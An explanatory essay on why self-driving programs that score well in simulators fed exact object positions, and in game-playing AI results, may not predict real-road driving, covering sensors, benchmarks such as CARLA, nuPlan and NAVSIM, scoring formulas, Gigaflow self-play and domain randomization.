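# Why success in simulated and simplified driving tests often fails to predict performance on real roads

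## How a self-driving car is built and how it is tested

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. The software uses data from the car's sensors, chiefly cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Waymo, which grew out of Google's 2009 self-driving project, had driven more than 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

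Developers do far more of their driving in simulation than on real roads. Waymo (2026) reported that its software had driven billions of simulated miles. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, and a programmer can repeat the same near miss a thousand times. But a simulator places every car and pedestrian, so it has an exact record of where they are, and many simulators give that record directly to the driving program. A car on a real road has to estimate those positions from noisy sensor measurements. Researchers disagree about how well a good score with the record predicts driving performance without it.

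### From sensor data to steering

The classical design for a self-driving car, as described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), runs four programs in sequence. Suppose the car is following a van towards a junction. Perception uses raw sensor data to find and classify objects, mark the drivable surface, and estimate each road user's position and speed. It typically outputs a list of boxes, one of which might represent the van as 22 metres ahead, two metres wide and moving at 6 metres per second. Prediction forecasts where the van and other road users will be over the next several seconds. The planner then chooses a path and a speed, here a gentle stop behind the van, and a controller converts the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. The cycle then repeats with new sensor data.

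Engineers like this design because they can debug or replace one part at a time. Its weakness is in how the parts connect. The planner works only from the list, so if perception misses a cyclist, the planner can send the car through the space where the cyclist is. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also points out that detection scores may have little bearing on planning, so a team can raise those scores without improving the driving.

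The alternative is an end-to-end system, in which one trained network turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands. Training uses errors in the final path to adjust the whole network, including the early layers that process pixels, so the network can learn to extract the information needed for driving. Axios lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies building such systems.

The two designs overlap more than their names suggest. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded, and many systems with that label still detect objects as an intermediate step. Waymo's system combines elements of both designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned codes (strings of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training). A second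 component uses both to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car. Training signals run through the whole model, which is why Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* considers the two companies' systems more alike than their reputations suggest. Waymo also has a separate safety program that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) criticizes pure end-to-end networks because people find it hard to see how such a network reached a decision.

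Whatever the design, some part of the computation has to turn sensor measurements into facts about the street. That part can be called "perception" even when engineers haven't defined it as a separate component.

### What the sensors measure

A self-driving car uses its cameras to read road signs and the colour of traffic lights. A single image does not measure distance directly, and raindrops, dirt, ice and glare all spoil it.

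Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, by day or night. It cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. Highly reflective signs can distort the cloud, and heavy spray from other vehicles interferes with the measurements. Waymo (2026) says its latest lidar is meant to reduce both problems.

Radar does the same with radio waves. It measures distance and speed directly and keeps working in rain, fog and dust, but its picture is coarser, so it is worse at identifying objects. Waymo combines all three sensors, while Tesla relies on cameras.

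### State and observation

The exact state is the full set of true facts about the scene. For example, *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), which describes a simulator from Waymo's research group, defines the state as the position, heading, velocity and dimensions of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, the colour of the traffic lights, and the edges of roads and lanes. An observation is what a system can measure, such as camera pixels or lidar returns.

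If a pedestrian is walking towards the road from behind a van parked at the kerb, the exact state includes the pedestrian's coordinates and walking speed. The camera image shows only the van, and the lidar points stop at the van's side. No processing can find the pedestrian in that one frame, because the sensor data contains no information about them. A program with the exact state can brake as soon as the pedestrian's path crosses its own, but a program with only the sensors must either slow down in case someone steps out, or wait until part of the pedestrian is visible and brake hard. Even when the pedestrian is in view, the sensors give only an estimate of position and speed, which may be wrong.

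Mathematicians call driving a partially observed decision problem. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the driver receives an observation *o* that depends on *s*, and the driver picks an action *a*. The next state depends, partly by chance, on *s* and *a*. The driver aims to earn the most total reward, which might be progress minus a large penalty for collisions. Since many states can produce the same observation, the best action depends on the whole history of observations, which the driver can summarise as a probability for each possible state. A two per cent chance that somebody is behind a van may be reason enough to slow down. If *o* equals *s*, the driver doesn't need those probabilities and the problem is much easier, but it is still not trivial, because the exact position of another car does not reveal what its driver will do next.

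A simulator that stores the exact state of a scene can still limit what each driver observes. Waymax lets users define these limits, and they could write a rule that hides people behind vans. Its default rule only converts positions to the car's own point of view and reduces map detail with distance, so the car can still observe a person behind a van.

### Open loop and closed loop

Tests also differ in whether the system's actions affect what happens next. In open-loop evaluation, the system receives a moment from a recorded drive and proposes a path, which the tester scores against the recording. The next moment comes from the recording too, whatever path the system proposed. In closed-loop evaluation, the system drives, and each action changes what it faces next.

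The difference between open-loop and closed-loop testing matters even for small errors. Suppose a system drifts two centimetres to the left at every step, with ten steps a second. In an open-loop test, it is only ever two centimetres off, because each step starts from the human driver's recorded position. In a closed-loop test, the errors add up, and if the system never corrects itself, the car is a metre off after five seconds and may be in another lane.

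Even in a closed-loop test, other traffic may not respond to the tested car. nuPlan, a benchmark from the self-driving company Motional, offers closed-loop tests with two kinds of traffic. In one, the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. In the other, they brake and follow according to a simple rule. Replayed traffic causes odd accidents, such as cars running straight into the tested car. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which unresponsive vehicles accounted for the vast majority of failures in closed-loop simulation.

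### The tests, from the barest to the fullest

*Simulators that give the driving program a list of objects* leave out perception. Waymax and nuPlan are both of this kind, and both start their scenes from recorded real traffic. Researchers use these simulators because they are fast. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) used another, PufferDrive, to give one driving program 630 years of driving in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. At each step the program received the positions, speeds and sizes of up to 63 nearby objects. Fu and colleagues deliberately left sensors out of Waymax because they considered learning a driving policy more a problem of behaviour than of perception.

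nuPlan's lists are also cleaner than any list a moving car could produce. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, took 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore and ran software over it afterwards to track every object. That software could look ahead in the recording as well as back, which no car can do in traffic. They excluded heavy rain and night driving because those conditions would have degraded the tracking. That is a sensible choice for a planning benchmark, but it also removes conditions in which a real planner would get its worst information.

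*Simulators that render images* also test perception, but with artificial sensor data. CARLA, the best-known open one, draws a three-dimensional town with computer graphics and simulates the sensors of a car driving through it. It doesn't fully reproduce the look and noise of real sensor data or the behaviour of real people. Entrants to CARLA's public leaderboard may use up to eight cameras, two lidars and four radars. Under its *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, teams may be banned if their programs use the simulator's own record of the scene. Outside the leaderboard, researchers can run CARLA with exact state, as Sisask and colleagues did in their tests, so a "CARLA result" may come from a program that never processed an image.

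*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a closed-loop benchmark that runs in CARLA with rendered sensor data. It has 220 routes of about 150 metres each, five for each of 44 situations, such as a car cutting in or a door opening into the lane. In the hidden pedestrian situation, a person walks into the lane from behind a parked vehicle.

*Replays of recorded drives*, such as NAVSIM, use real sensor data, but the system's actions can't change the recording. In NAVSIM, the system under test receives camera and lidar frames covering at most the last 1.5 seconds and commits to a single plan for the next four seconds. The software then moves the car along that plan in a simplified view from above, while everyone else moves as recorded. It checks whether the car collides or leaves the road, and scores progress and comfort. The system receives no new sensor data while the plan is carried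 out. *NAVSIM* (2024) presents this as a middle ground between open-loop and closed-loop testing, since it scores what the plan would lead to instead of its distance from the human's path. It is still open-loop by the definition above, because the system's actions don't affect what it sees.

*Scenes rebuilt from real recordings* are meant to keep both the real appearance and the closed loop. HUGSIM, which *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) uses as a test, applies 3D Gaussian splatting to reconstruct a street from camera footage as many small coloured blobs. The software can then draw the street from positions the recording car never occupied, and the surrounding vehicles react to the car being tested. Waymo's newest simulator can start with a real event and continue it with camera and lidar data from a generative model. In both simulators,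 the further the car strays from the recorded path, the more the software has to make up.

On a *closed track*, engineers test the physical car, with its real sensors, tyres and brakes. They choose what the car will meet, so the tests leave out whatever they did not think of.

*Public roads* have all the conditions of real driving, but testers cannot control them. They cannot arrange for a child to run into the street, or repeat the event with the next software version. The worst situations are also rare enough that a fleet may drive for a very long time between them. Waymo gives this as a reason for simulating events before its cars encounter them.

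### Driving Score

The main score in CARLA, and in Bench2Drive, is the Driving Score. For one route it is the percentage of the route that the car completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction:

Driving Score = route completion × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

The factors in CARLA's version 2.0 rules include 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. A car that drives faultlessly for 42 per cent of the route and then gets stuck also scores 42, so the score alone does not distinguish a dangerous driver from a timid one. The overall score is the average over all routes.

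When penalties were multiplied together, a car could score higher by stopping early. A car that hits another vehicle once in every tenth of the route would score 20 × 0.60² = 7.2 if it stopped after a fifth of the way, but 100 × 0.60¹⁰, or about 0.6, if it finished. Teams noticed this, and CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 for that reason. The new formula, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, divides route completion by one plus the sum of the penalties, with new values of 0.70 for a vehicle collision and 0.40 for running a red light. The same car now scores 8.3 if it stops early and 12.5 if it finishes, and the drive that scored 42 under the old formula scores about 48.

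The version of Bench2Drive that Jia and colleagues published calculates its Driving Score by multiplication, but this benchmark also has variants. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of running it, which differ in how they treat slow driving and time limits. Hydra-NeXt, an end-to-end system, scores 65.89 under one and 73.86 under the other. Two Driving Scores are comparable only if they were calculated under the same rules and the two programs received the same kind of input. A score of 90 might belong to a program that was given every pedestrian's coordinates, or to one that had to detect the pedestrians in computer-generated images.

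## The view that exact game state leaves out the hardest part of driving

A program that receives the exact game state doesn't have to perceive its surroundings. On this view, perception is the hardest part of driving, so a champion's score in a game is weak evidence of how well a car will drive when it has to work out for itself what is around it. In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) criticize self-play training in which driving programs learn from exact positions and speeds, including those of road users no camera could pick up. Such training, they write, "assumes that perception is solved", and so it "solves an easier problem than deployment poses". In self-play, copies of one program control every road user in a simulation, a method that produced Gigaflow and other strong simulated drivers.

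The same complaint applies to the video game results that raised hopes for machine driving in the first place.

### What the game programs received

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions two games to none at Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five fight over a map. It then won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games against the public. Human players watch a screen, but OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values from the game engine at every step, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). For each visible unit these included its coordinates, the direction it faced, its speed, and its health over the last 16 steps. A grid of 14 by 14 squares marked where a character could walk. The program got all of this at once, whereas a human has to click around the map and menus to find it. Dota 2 hides whatever is too far from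 a team's own units and buildings, and this rule applied to OpenAI Five too.

Later in 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II, a strategy game about building and commanding armies, and rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. DeepMind (2019) described the input to an earlier version as "a list of units and their properties". The Grandmaster version also worked from a list, so it never had to recognise a unit from its picture. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes its "camera view", a rule about which part of the map the program gets in full detail. Enemy units outside that area are listed with some of their attributes missing.

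Gran Turismo, a PlayStation racing game with realistic car physics, is the closest of these games to driving. Sony AI's program, Gran Turismo Sophy, beat a team of four of the world's best players in October 2021. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports that the game's software interface gave Sophy the position, velocity and acceleration of the cars around it. Sophy also had a fixed map of the track, from which it received 60 points along each edge and along the centre line, covering roughly the next six seconds of travel. It also received the load on each tyre and the tyre's slip angle.

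Vinyals and colleagues listed self-driving cars among the real-world problems that resemble StarCraft in requiring quick decisions based on imperfect information. Wurman and colleagues wrote that their techniques "may soon have an effect on real-world systems" and gave autonomous vehicles as one example.

Sony's researchers have since trained programs that receive less of the exact game state than Sophy did. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that drives from a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, plus 17 numbers about the car's own motion and controls that a real car could measure. Alone on the track, it beat the best lap of more than 130,000 human players in each of three combinations of track and car. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive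 Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera-based program that started last against 19 opponents, all driven by the game's built-in software, and consistently finished first.

### Atari as a test of the argument

Work on Atari games looks like a counterexample. In 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks to play Atari 2600 games from the screen image, without giving them a list of objects. They shrank each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and supplied the last four frames so that the network could tell which way things were moving. In a game such as Pong, the network had to find the ball and the paddle by itself, which is perception.

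However, this perception was unusually easy. The console had 128 colours and built its characters from a small set of fixed shapes. The researchers ran the games in an emulator, software that imitates the console, so the pixels reached the network without passing through a lens, a sensor or rain. A ball in a given place looked the same every time. Each network also played the game it had trained on, so it never had to recognise a new kind of ball.

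The Atari results therefore refute the claim that game programs succeed only because they don't have to process images. They are much weaker evidence against the more defensible claim that games leave out what makes road images hard to interpret. Road images are noisy, objects block the view, and the next cyclist may look unlike any in the training data. A game can require a program to process pixels without presenting any of these difficulties.

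### Four things a game can remove

"Perception" is too broad a term here, and splitting it into hidden objects, measurement noise, unfamiliar appearance, and delay or uncertainty in control makes the argument clearer. Games differ in which of these problems they include.

| Program | Hidden objects | Measurement noise | Unfamiliar appearance | Delay or uncertain control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Enemy units out of sight | None | No images | Acts on every fourth frame |
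| AlphaStar | Enemy units out of sight | None | No images | About 110 milliseconds of delay |
| Gran Turismo Sophy | None among nearby cars | None | No images | Realistic car physics, occasional network delays |
| Atari networks | Few | None | Same graphics in training and test | Emulator waits for each action |
| Camera-based Gran Turismo, 2024 | Parts of the track | None, except in added tests | Fixed lighting for each track | Realistic car physics, but the game waits in training |
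| Camera-based Gran Turismo, 2025 | Other cars and parts of the track | None | One car type and fixed weather for each track | Realistic car physics, but the game waits in training |

Dota 2 and StarCraft II also hide some objects from the player, but they define clearly which areas are out of view. OpenAI Five's input included the fraction of each map square that was visible, whereas a car's software has to infer where its view is blocked.

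When a simulator gives a driving program the exact state, usually nothing is hidden from it. Yin and colleagues measured how this affects driving. They trained one program on exact state and another on simple rendered views from four cameras, using the same streets and training recipe. Then they deleted one nearby road user from a scene and measured how much each program's probability of braking changed. Over 88,000 such deletions, the camera program's response was smaller when the road user was harder to see, and zero when the road user was completely hidden. The exact-state program still responded to road users it could not have seen from the driver's seat.

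They also let both programs approach blind corners. When a car was approaching out of sight, the camera program drove more slowly, which gave it more room when the car appeared. At similar corners with no car coming, the exact-state program accelerated, while the camera program was as careful as before. I would give this result more weight than any game score because it concerns planning as well as perception. A driver who knows that the side road is empty has no reason to slow down for it, so training on exact state does not encourage the habit.

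None of the game programs had to cope with sensor noise in normal play. Vasco and colleagues later added noise to the inputs of their camera-based driver. With 2 per cent noise in the measurements of the car's own motion, every trained version they tested still completed its laps. With 4 per cent only a third did, and above 6 per cent none could drive. The program tolerated more noise in the image. It coped when a random tenth of the pixels turned black, but completed no laps when a fifth did.

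Noise in a real sensor has more structure than these artificial disturbances. It often grows with distance, as the worked example below shows for a stereo camera.

Vasco and colleagues also changed the time of day in the game. The track and the car stayed the same, but the light and the clouds were different, and the program, which had set superhuman lap times, could no longer complete a lap. They had not trained it for other conditions and say that this was outside the scope of their work, so more varied training might still help.

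Most simulated streets are much plainer than Gran Turismo. Yin and colleagues render road users as flat-shaded boxes, with one color each for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. A network that learns to drive from these images has to deal with blocked sightlines, but it never has to recognize a person in a dark coat. Yin and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their images and those from real cameras, and leave closing it to later work.

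**Delay and uncertainty in control.** A real car takes time to process its sensor data, and its brakes and tyres respond differently in different conditions. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), a car with a delay of 110 milliseconds, about the same as AlphaStar's, travels 1.65 metres before it acts on what it measured.

Racing games are most realistic here, which counts against the view. Sophy drove at the limit of its tyres' grip, in a game that ran in real time and sometimes delivered data late. Training was easier for the camera-based programs, because the researchers made the game pause until each command arrived. In the standard test at the Monza track, with the game still pausing for commands, the program of Vasco and colleagues beat the fastest human on 94 per cent of laps. The same program did so on 69.3 per cent of laps when they ran it in real time. A version both trained and tested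 in real time did so on 7.45 per cent. The trained program also performed badly in cars more powerful than the one it had trained in.

### A worked example of noise

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. An object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and this shift, which engineers call disparity, gets smaller as the object gets farther away. If *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the spacing of the lenses in metres and *d* the disparity in pixels, the distance *Z* is

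Z = f × B / d

A small error in the disparity therefore produces a distance error of about

distance error = Z² × disparity error / (f × B)

If a stereo camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, lenses 0.3 metres apart and a typical disparity error of a quarter of a pixel, a van 20 metres away has a disparity of 15 pixels. The distance error is then 400 × 0.25 / 300, or 0.33 metres, which is small enough for most purposes. At 80 metres, four times as far away, the disparity is only 3.75 pixels and the error is sixteen times as large, at 6,400 × 0.25 / 300, or 5.3 metres, which is longer than most cars.

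Speed estimates are even less accurate. The simplest one takes two distance readings half a second apart and divides the difference by the time. If the errors in the two readings are independent, the error in the difference is √2 times the error in one reading. At 20 metres, where each reading is off by 0.33 metres, the speed is off by √2 × 0.33 / 0.5, or about 0.9 metres per second. At 80 metres it is off by about 15 metres per second, so two readings alone would not let a car reliably tell a parked van from one moving at city speed.

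A competent engineer would use more than two readings. A tracking filter combines many frames with an assumption about how vehicles move, so random errors partly cancel. Suppose the camera takes 20 frames a second, the errors are independent and the van keeps a constant speed. Fitting a straight line through one second of readings then reduces the speed error at 80 metres to about 3.8 metres per second, and using two seconds of readings reduces it to about 1.4. Radar measures speed directly and can be more accurate still.

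Filtering can still give wrong estimates. The van may brake during those two seconds, which makes the assumption of constant speed wrong just when it matters. Averaging also does not reduce an error that is the same in every frame, such as one from a camera that has shifted slightly in its mount.

Now suppose the car is waiting to turn across the path of an oncoming van, 80 metres away and moving at 15 metres per second. The van will arrive in 5.3 seconds. With one second of filtering, the typical speed error alone means the estimated arrival time could be anywhere from 4.3 to 7.1 seconds, and about a third of the time the error is larger. The driver therefore cannot tell from the estimate whether a five-second turn is safe. A simulator that supplies exact state gives the speed as 15 metres per second from the first frame, so a driver in the simulator can take gaps that a careful driver with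 a camera would have to refuse.

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of driving in CARLA. It studied a common training method in which a program with sensors imitates an expert program with exact state. The researchers were concerned that the expert reacts to hidden road users, and that it receives noiseless speeds and accelerations, "enabling confident planning with minimal safety margins". The expert can drive safely through narrow gaps, but a student that copies it from camera images may not. The researchers therefore made the expert more cautious. It now brakes for visible hazards nearby even when it predicts no collision, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming cars as larger than they are when it turns across traffic.

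### The reply: planning is hard too

The best reply accepts nearly all of this but denies that it makes the game results unimportant. Choosing what to do is difficult even with perfect information, and researchers who want to study that choice have good reason to leave perception out. Berner and colleagues explained at the time that they gave OpenAI Five data instead of pixels because they wanted to study strategic planning, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied their computing needs many times. Waymax's developers made a similar choice when they left out sensors.

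The records of the game programs support them. In July 2021, Sophy already had exact information about every nearby car, but the human team still won by 86 points to 70. Sony's researchers then enlarged the network and improved the training, and Sophy won the rematch by 104 to 52. AlphaStar provides even clearer evidence because its interface stayed the same as it improved, so better perception cannot explain the gain. After learning only to imitate human games, it rated above 84 per cent of players, and further training against a league of its own variants took it above 99.8 per cent.

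Sophy had to learn some things that exact coordinates don't provide and that would also matter on a road. When it trained only against copies of itself, it was unprepared for human drivers, who might brake a fraction of a second earlier than it would at a difficult corner, and it risked hitting them from behind. Wurman and colleagues had to add more varied opponents. They also struggled to turn racing etiquette into a reward, because human stewards judge collisions by context.

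Exact state can also help train a driver that will never have it. The camera-based Gran Turismo programs learned with the help of a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from an action and is used only during training. The critic received the exact shape of the track and, in the 2025 version, the exact positions and motion of nearby opponents. The driver received only the image and the car's own motion. When Lee and colleagues gave the critic the same limited input as the driver, the program failed to win most of its races. When they removed the driver's memory of earlier frames, it could not overtake a single car. The successful program had learned to keep track of opponents it could no longer see and to judge their speed from several frames, which is a good part of what people who object to exact state say a driver needs.

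This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks game results are worthless for driving, but a weaker one to the claim that planning learned on exact state can simply be joined to a perception system later. That would work if good planning were the same skill whatever the quality of the input, and the blind corners suggest it is not. Slowing down for what might be there and passing up a gap in traffic because the speed of oncoming cars is uncertain are planning decisions that only make sense when a driver has incomplete information.

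How much of the skill transfers probably depends on the situation. When the car is following a van 20 metres ahead in clear daylight, the estimated state is close to the true one, so a planner trained on exact state should have little to relearn. At 80 metres, or beside a row of parked cars, the planner would have to learn a caution that its training never rewarded. None of these experiments measures whether perception or planning is harder overall, so "hardest" remains a judgement. The evidence is much better for the narrower claim that a planner trained without uncertainty has not learned to drive with it.

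## The view that driving skill learned in simulation transfers

A driving program may become overconfident if its simulator gives it the exact position and speed of every car, including those hidden around blind corners. Supporters of simulation propose changing the simulator to prevent this. Programmers can add noise to the data the program receives, vary how its car responds, and surround it with drivers whose intentions it does not know. Supporters expect a program that has coped with thousands of slightly different simulated worlds to handle the real one. Simulated driving is also cheap enough for the program to practise far longer than any fleet of real cars could.

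The best evidence for this view comes from Gigaflow, a simulated driver from Apple, and Swift, a racing drone. Gigaflow has by far the larger scale, but it has driven only in simulation. Swift has flown on a real racetrack with a 75-metre lap.

### How Gigaflow learned to drive

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, ran 38,400 simulated worlds in parallel on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. They stretched, sheared and mirrored eight of CARLA's maps to make 128 variants. Road users started at random places and tried to reach random destinations. Because training was by self-play, a single network learned from the experience of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian.

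At each step the network receives its own vehicle's speed, steering angle and position in the lane. It also receives points along the lanes ahead, marked with the remaining distance to the destination as on a satnav, and a denser set of points along the nearest road edges. For each of the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres, it receives the position, heading, velocity and size, but not the acceleration, destination or driving style. It then picks one of 12 combinations of changes to the vehicle's forward and sideways acceleration.

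The researchers made this information imperfect by adding noise to the vehicle's own state and to its movements. During training, they also hid a random 40 per cent of the road-edge points and half of the lane points. Up to 5 per cent of drivers occasionally fail to register other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason. But the simulator does not model blocked sightlines, so a hidden pedestrian still appears in the list unless 20 other road users are nearer.

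The rewards vary too. A driver gains reward for reaching its destination and loses some for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and running red lights. The penalty for a collision is

penalty = α + 0.1 × speed

where the simulator draws α at random between 0 and 3 for each driver. At 10 metres per second, a collision costs the most cautious driver 4 points and the most reckless driver 1. Each driver knows its own weights but not anybody else's. The resulting traffic includes careful drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few who drive against the flow, and the network has to cope with all of them without knowing which is which. After training, the researchers can choose a driving style by setting the weights.

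The vehicles also vary in size, from the footprint of a pedestrian to seven metres long, and their throttle and steering responses range from 0.8 to 1.25 times normal. Traffic lights change at random intervals, and in a fifth of training episodes they don't work.

Most driving is uneventful, so the software discards the part of the experience that went much as the network had predicted, about 80 per cent, and learns from the rest. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. The researchers estimate a cost of less than $5 per million km, which comes to less than $8,000 for the whole run. The amount of driving seems to matter, because many of the harder skills, such as turning across oncoming traffic, became reliable only after between 90 million and 1.6 billion km.

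### Results on tests it had not trained for

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one trained policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without training it on any of them. It beat the best earlier score on each, although the earlier systems had each been trained or hand-built for one benchmark.

| Test | Gigaflow | Best earlier score | How the other vehicles behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 93 | 90 | Fixed rules, plus staged surprises |
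| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 | Fixed rules, plus staged surprises |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 | Fixed rules, plus staged surprises |
| nuPlan, Val14 scenes | 93.8 | 92.2 | Follow the lane and the car in front |
| Waymax | 99.16 | 94.3 | Follow the path a human took, reacting to the car in front |

A hand-written expert program held the earlier CARLA record. Like Gigaflow, it received exact state, so the comparison is fair, but it provides no evidence about camera-based drivers. Gigaflow had trained on distorted copies of CARLA maps, so the CARLA roads were not wholly new to it, while the nuPlan and Waymax roads were. The researchers devised the overall Waymax score themselves, from distance driven, collisions and departures from the road.

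The researchers watched recordings of the remaining collisions to find out who was to blame. In nuPlan there were 15 in 1,118 scenes. Nine were unavoidable, for instance because another road user appeared inside the car. In four, a pedestrian replayed from a recording walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving, and in two, another driver ran a red light. In Waymax there were 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The simulated traffic caused 104, and in another 78 the scene began with the vehicles already touching. The researchers judged the other five avoidable and Gigaflow's fault.

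The Gigaflow researchers published the videos, which makes these judgements easier to trust. Their judgement about CARLA's pedestrians is more debatable. About a fifth of Gigaflow's infractions in CARLA involved a pedestrian or cyclist darting into the road, and the researchers consider this a flaw of the benchmark because the pedestrian does not react when the car swerves. But people do sometimes run into the road without looking, and a driver who expects this can slow down beforehand.

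The nuPlan and Waymax results are the most relevant to real roads. Both benchmarks derive their lists of objects from real sensor data, so some traffic-light colours are wrong and some obstacles appear late. Gigaflow handled these errors after training with only crude artificial noise. This is evidence that driving skill transfers, but from one list of objects to another, and nuPlan's lists contain unusually few errors.

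A system with a high nuPlan score does not necessarily drive better than a person. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that human drivers' recorded paths score only 82.05 on the same test. This is because the surrounding cars in the simulation behave differently than they did when the drive was recorded, and a recorded path cannot react to them.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

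In a separate test in its own simulator, Gigaflow drove more than 3 million km on average before a collision or a departure from the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give two human figures "for reference": American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, and a study of ride-hailing in San Francisco found one crash per 24,800 km. A reader could easily conclude that Gigaflow is between 4 and 120 times as safe as a person.

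The test conditions rule that out. For this run, the researchers removed the noise in how vehicles move and replaced the random traffic lights with CARLA's standard ones. Each world had 50 vehicles, all roughly the size of cars, and no pedestrians or heavy trucks. The policy made 15 decisions a second instead of about three, and it perceived vehicles as slightly larger than they were, which left a safety margin. Above all, every vehicle was driven by a copy of the same policy, with its weights set for caution.

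A human driver's crash record includes collisions with people who were drunk, distracted or worse at driving. In Gigaflow's test, every driver was careful and was given the positions of nearby vehicles. Sisask and colleagues measured how much other drivers' caution matters in their similar simulator, which gave each vehicle a random weight for avoiding collisions. The 10 per cent of vehicles with the lowest weights were involved in 49 per cent of collisions, though only about 19 per cent of randomly chosen pairs would include one of them.

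Gigaflow's policy drove for 17.5 years between incidents among copies of itself. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 eight-second scenes, which amount to about 98 hours of driving. That is roughly one collision every half hour, or one every 20 hours if only the five avoidable ones count. The Waymax figure is not a fair crash rate either, because its scenes begin abruptly in the middle of traffic. But the size of the difference shows how much the result depends on the other drivers on the road.

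One difference in counting makes Gigaflow look worse in the comparison, because its figure includes every contact, however light, while human drivers don't report many of their minor crashes to the police. Even the two human figures differ by a factor of 33, depending on where people were driving and which crashes were counted.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues present the 3 million km mainly as evidence that their software can simulate traffic for long periods without breaking down, and the figure supports that well. They worked entirely in simulation, and they write that techniques for moving policies into reality must come "before claims can be made" about how well such policies work in the physical world. They add that they largely abstracted perception away and that an operational system would need much closer modelling of sensors. Researchers have since begun work on that step by extending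 self-play to camera images, in Pictura and in the systems described in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) and *Argus* (2026).

### Varying the simulator on purpose

Engineers call Gigaflow's variation of vehicles and responses domain randomization. Suppose θ stands for the settings of a simulator, such as tyre grip or how far the wheels turn for a given command, and J(π, θ) is the average reward that policy π earns under those settings. Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest J at one chosen value of θ. With domain randomization, the simulator draws a new θ for each episode, and training looks for the policy with the highest average:

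maximise the average of J(π, θ) over θ drawn from a range p(θ)

Nobody then has to know the real car's settings exactly. It is enough, in principle, that they fall somewhere within the range.

Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia wanted a self-play driver that they could eventually put in a real car in Tartu, so they trained it on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) similarly uses self-play on the map of a new city to adapt a driver to it. The Tartu simulator multiplies each car's steering and acceleration commands by factors between 0.9 and 1.1, which the policy does not receive as input. A command to turn the wheels by 10 degrees may therefore turn them by anywhere from 9 to 11. Gigaflow's drivers did receive their own response factors as input.

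Without the hidden factors, the Tartu policies steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress in CARLA, whose cars have more complicated steering and acceleration. A policy that has only driven a car with perfect steering can learn exactly which command suits each bend. When the steering is unpredictable, it has to keep checking its angle to the lane and correcting, which also works in a car it has never driven. The policies needed this help to move between two simulators that both gave them exact positions, so they would presumably need at least as much to drive a real car.

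Even with the hidden factors, the two Tartu policies had Driving Scores of only 30 and 29 on CARLA's Leaderboard 1.0 test routes, against Gigaflow's 93. The policy that scored 29 completed 84 per cent of its routes on average, and Sisask and colleagues found that its record on collisions with vehicles and pedestrians was broadly similar to Gigaflow's. The policy lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules.

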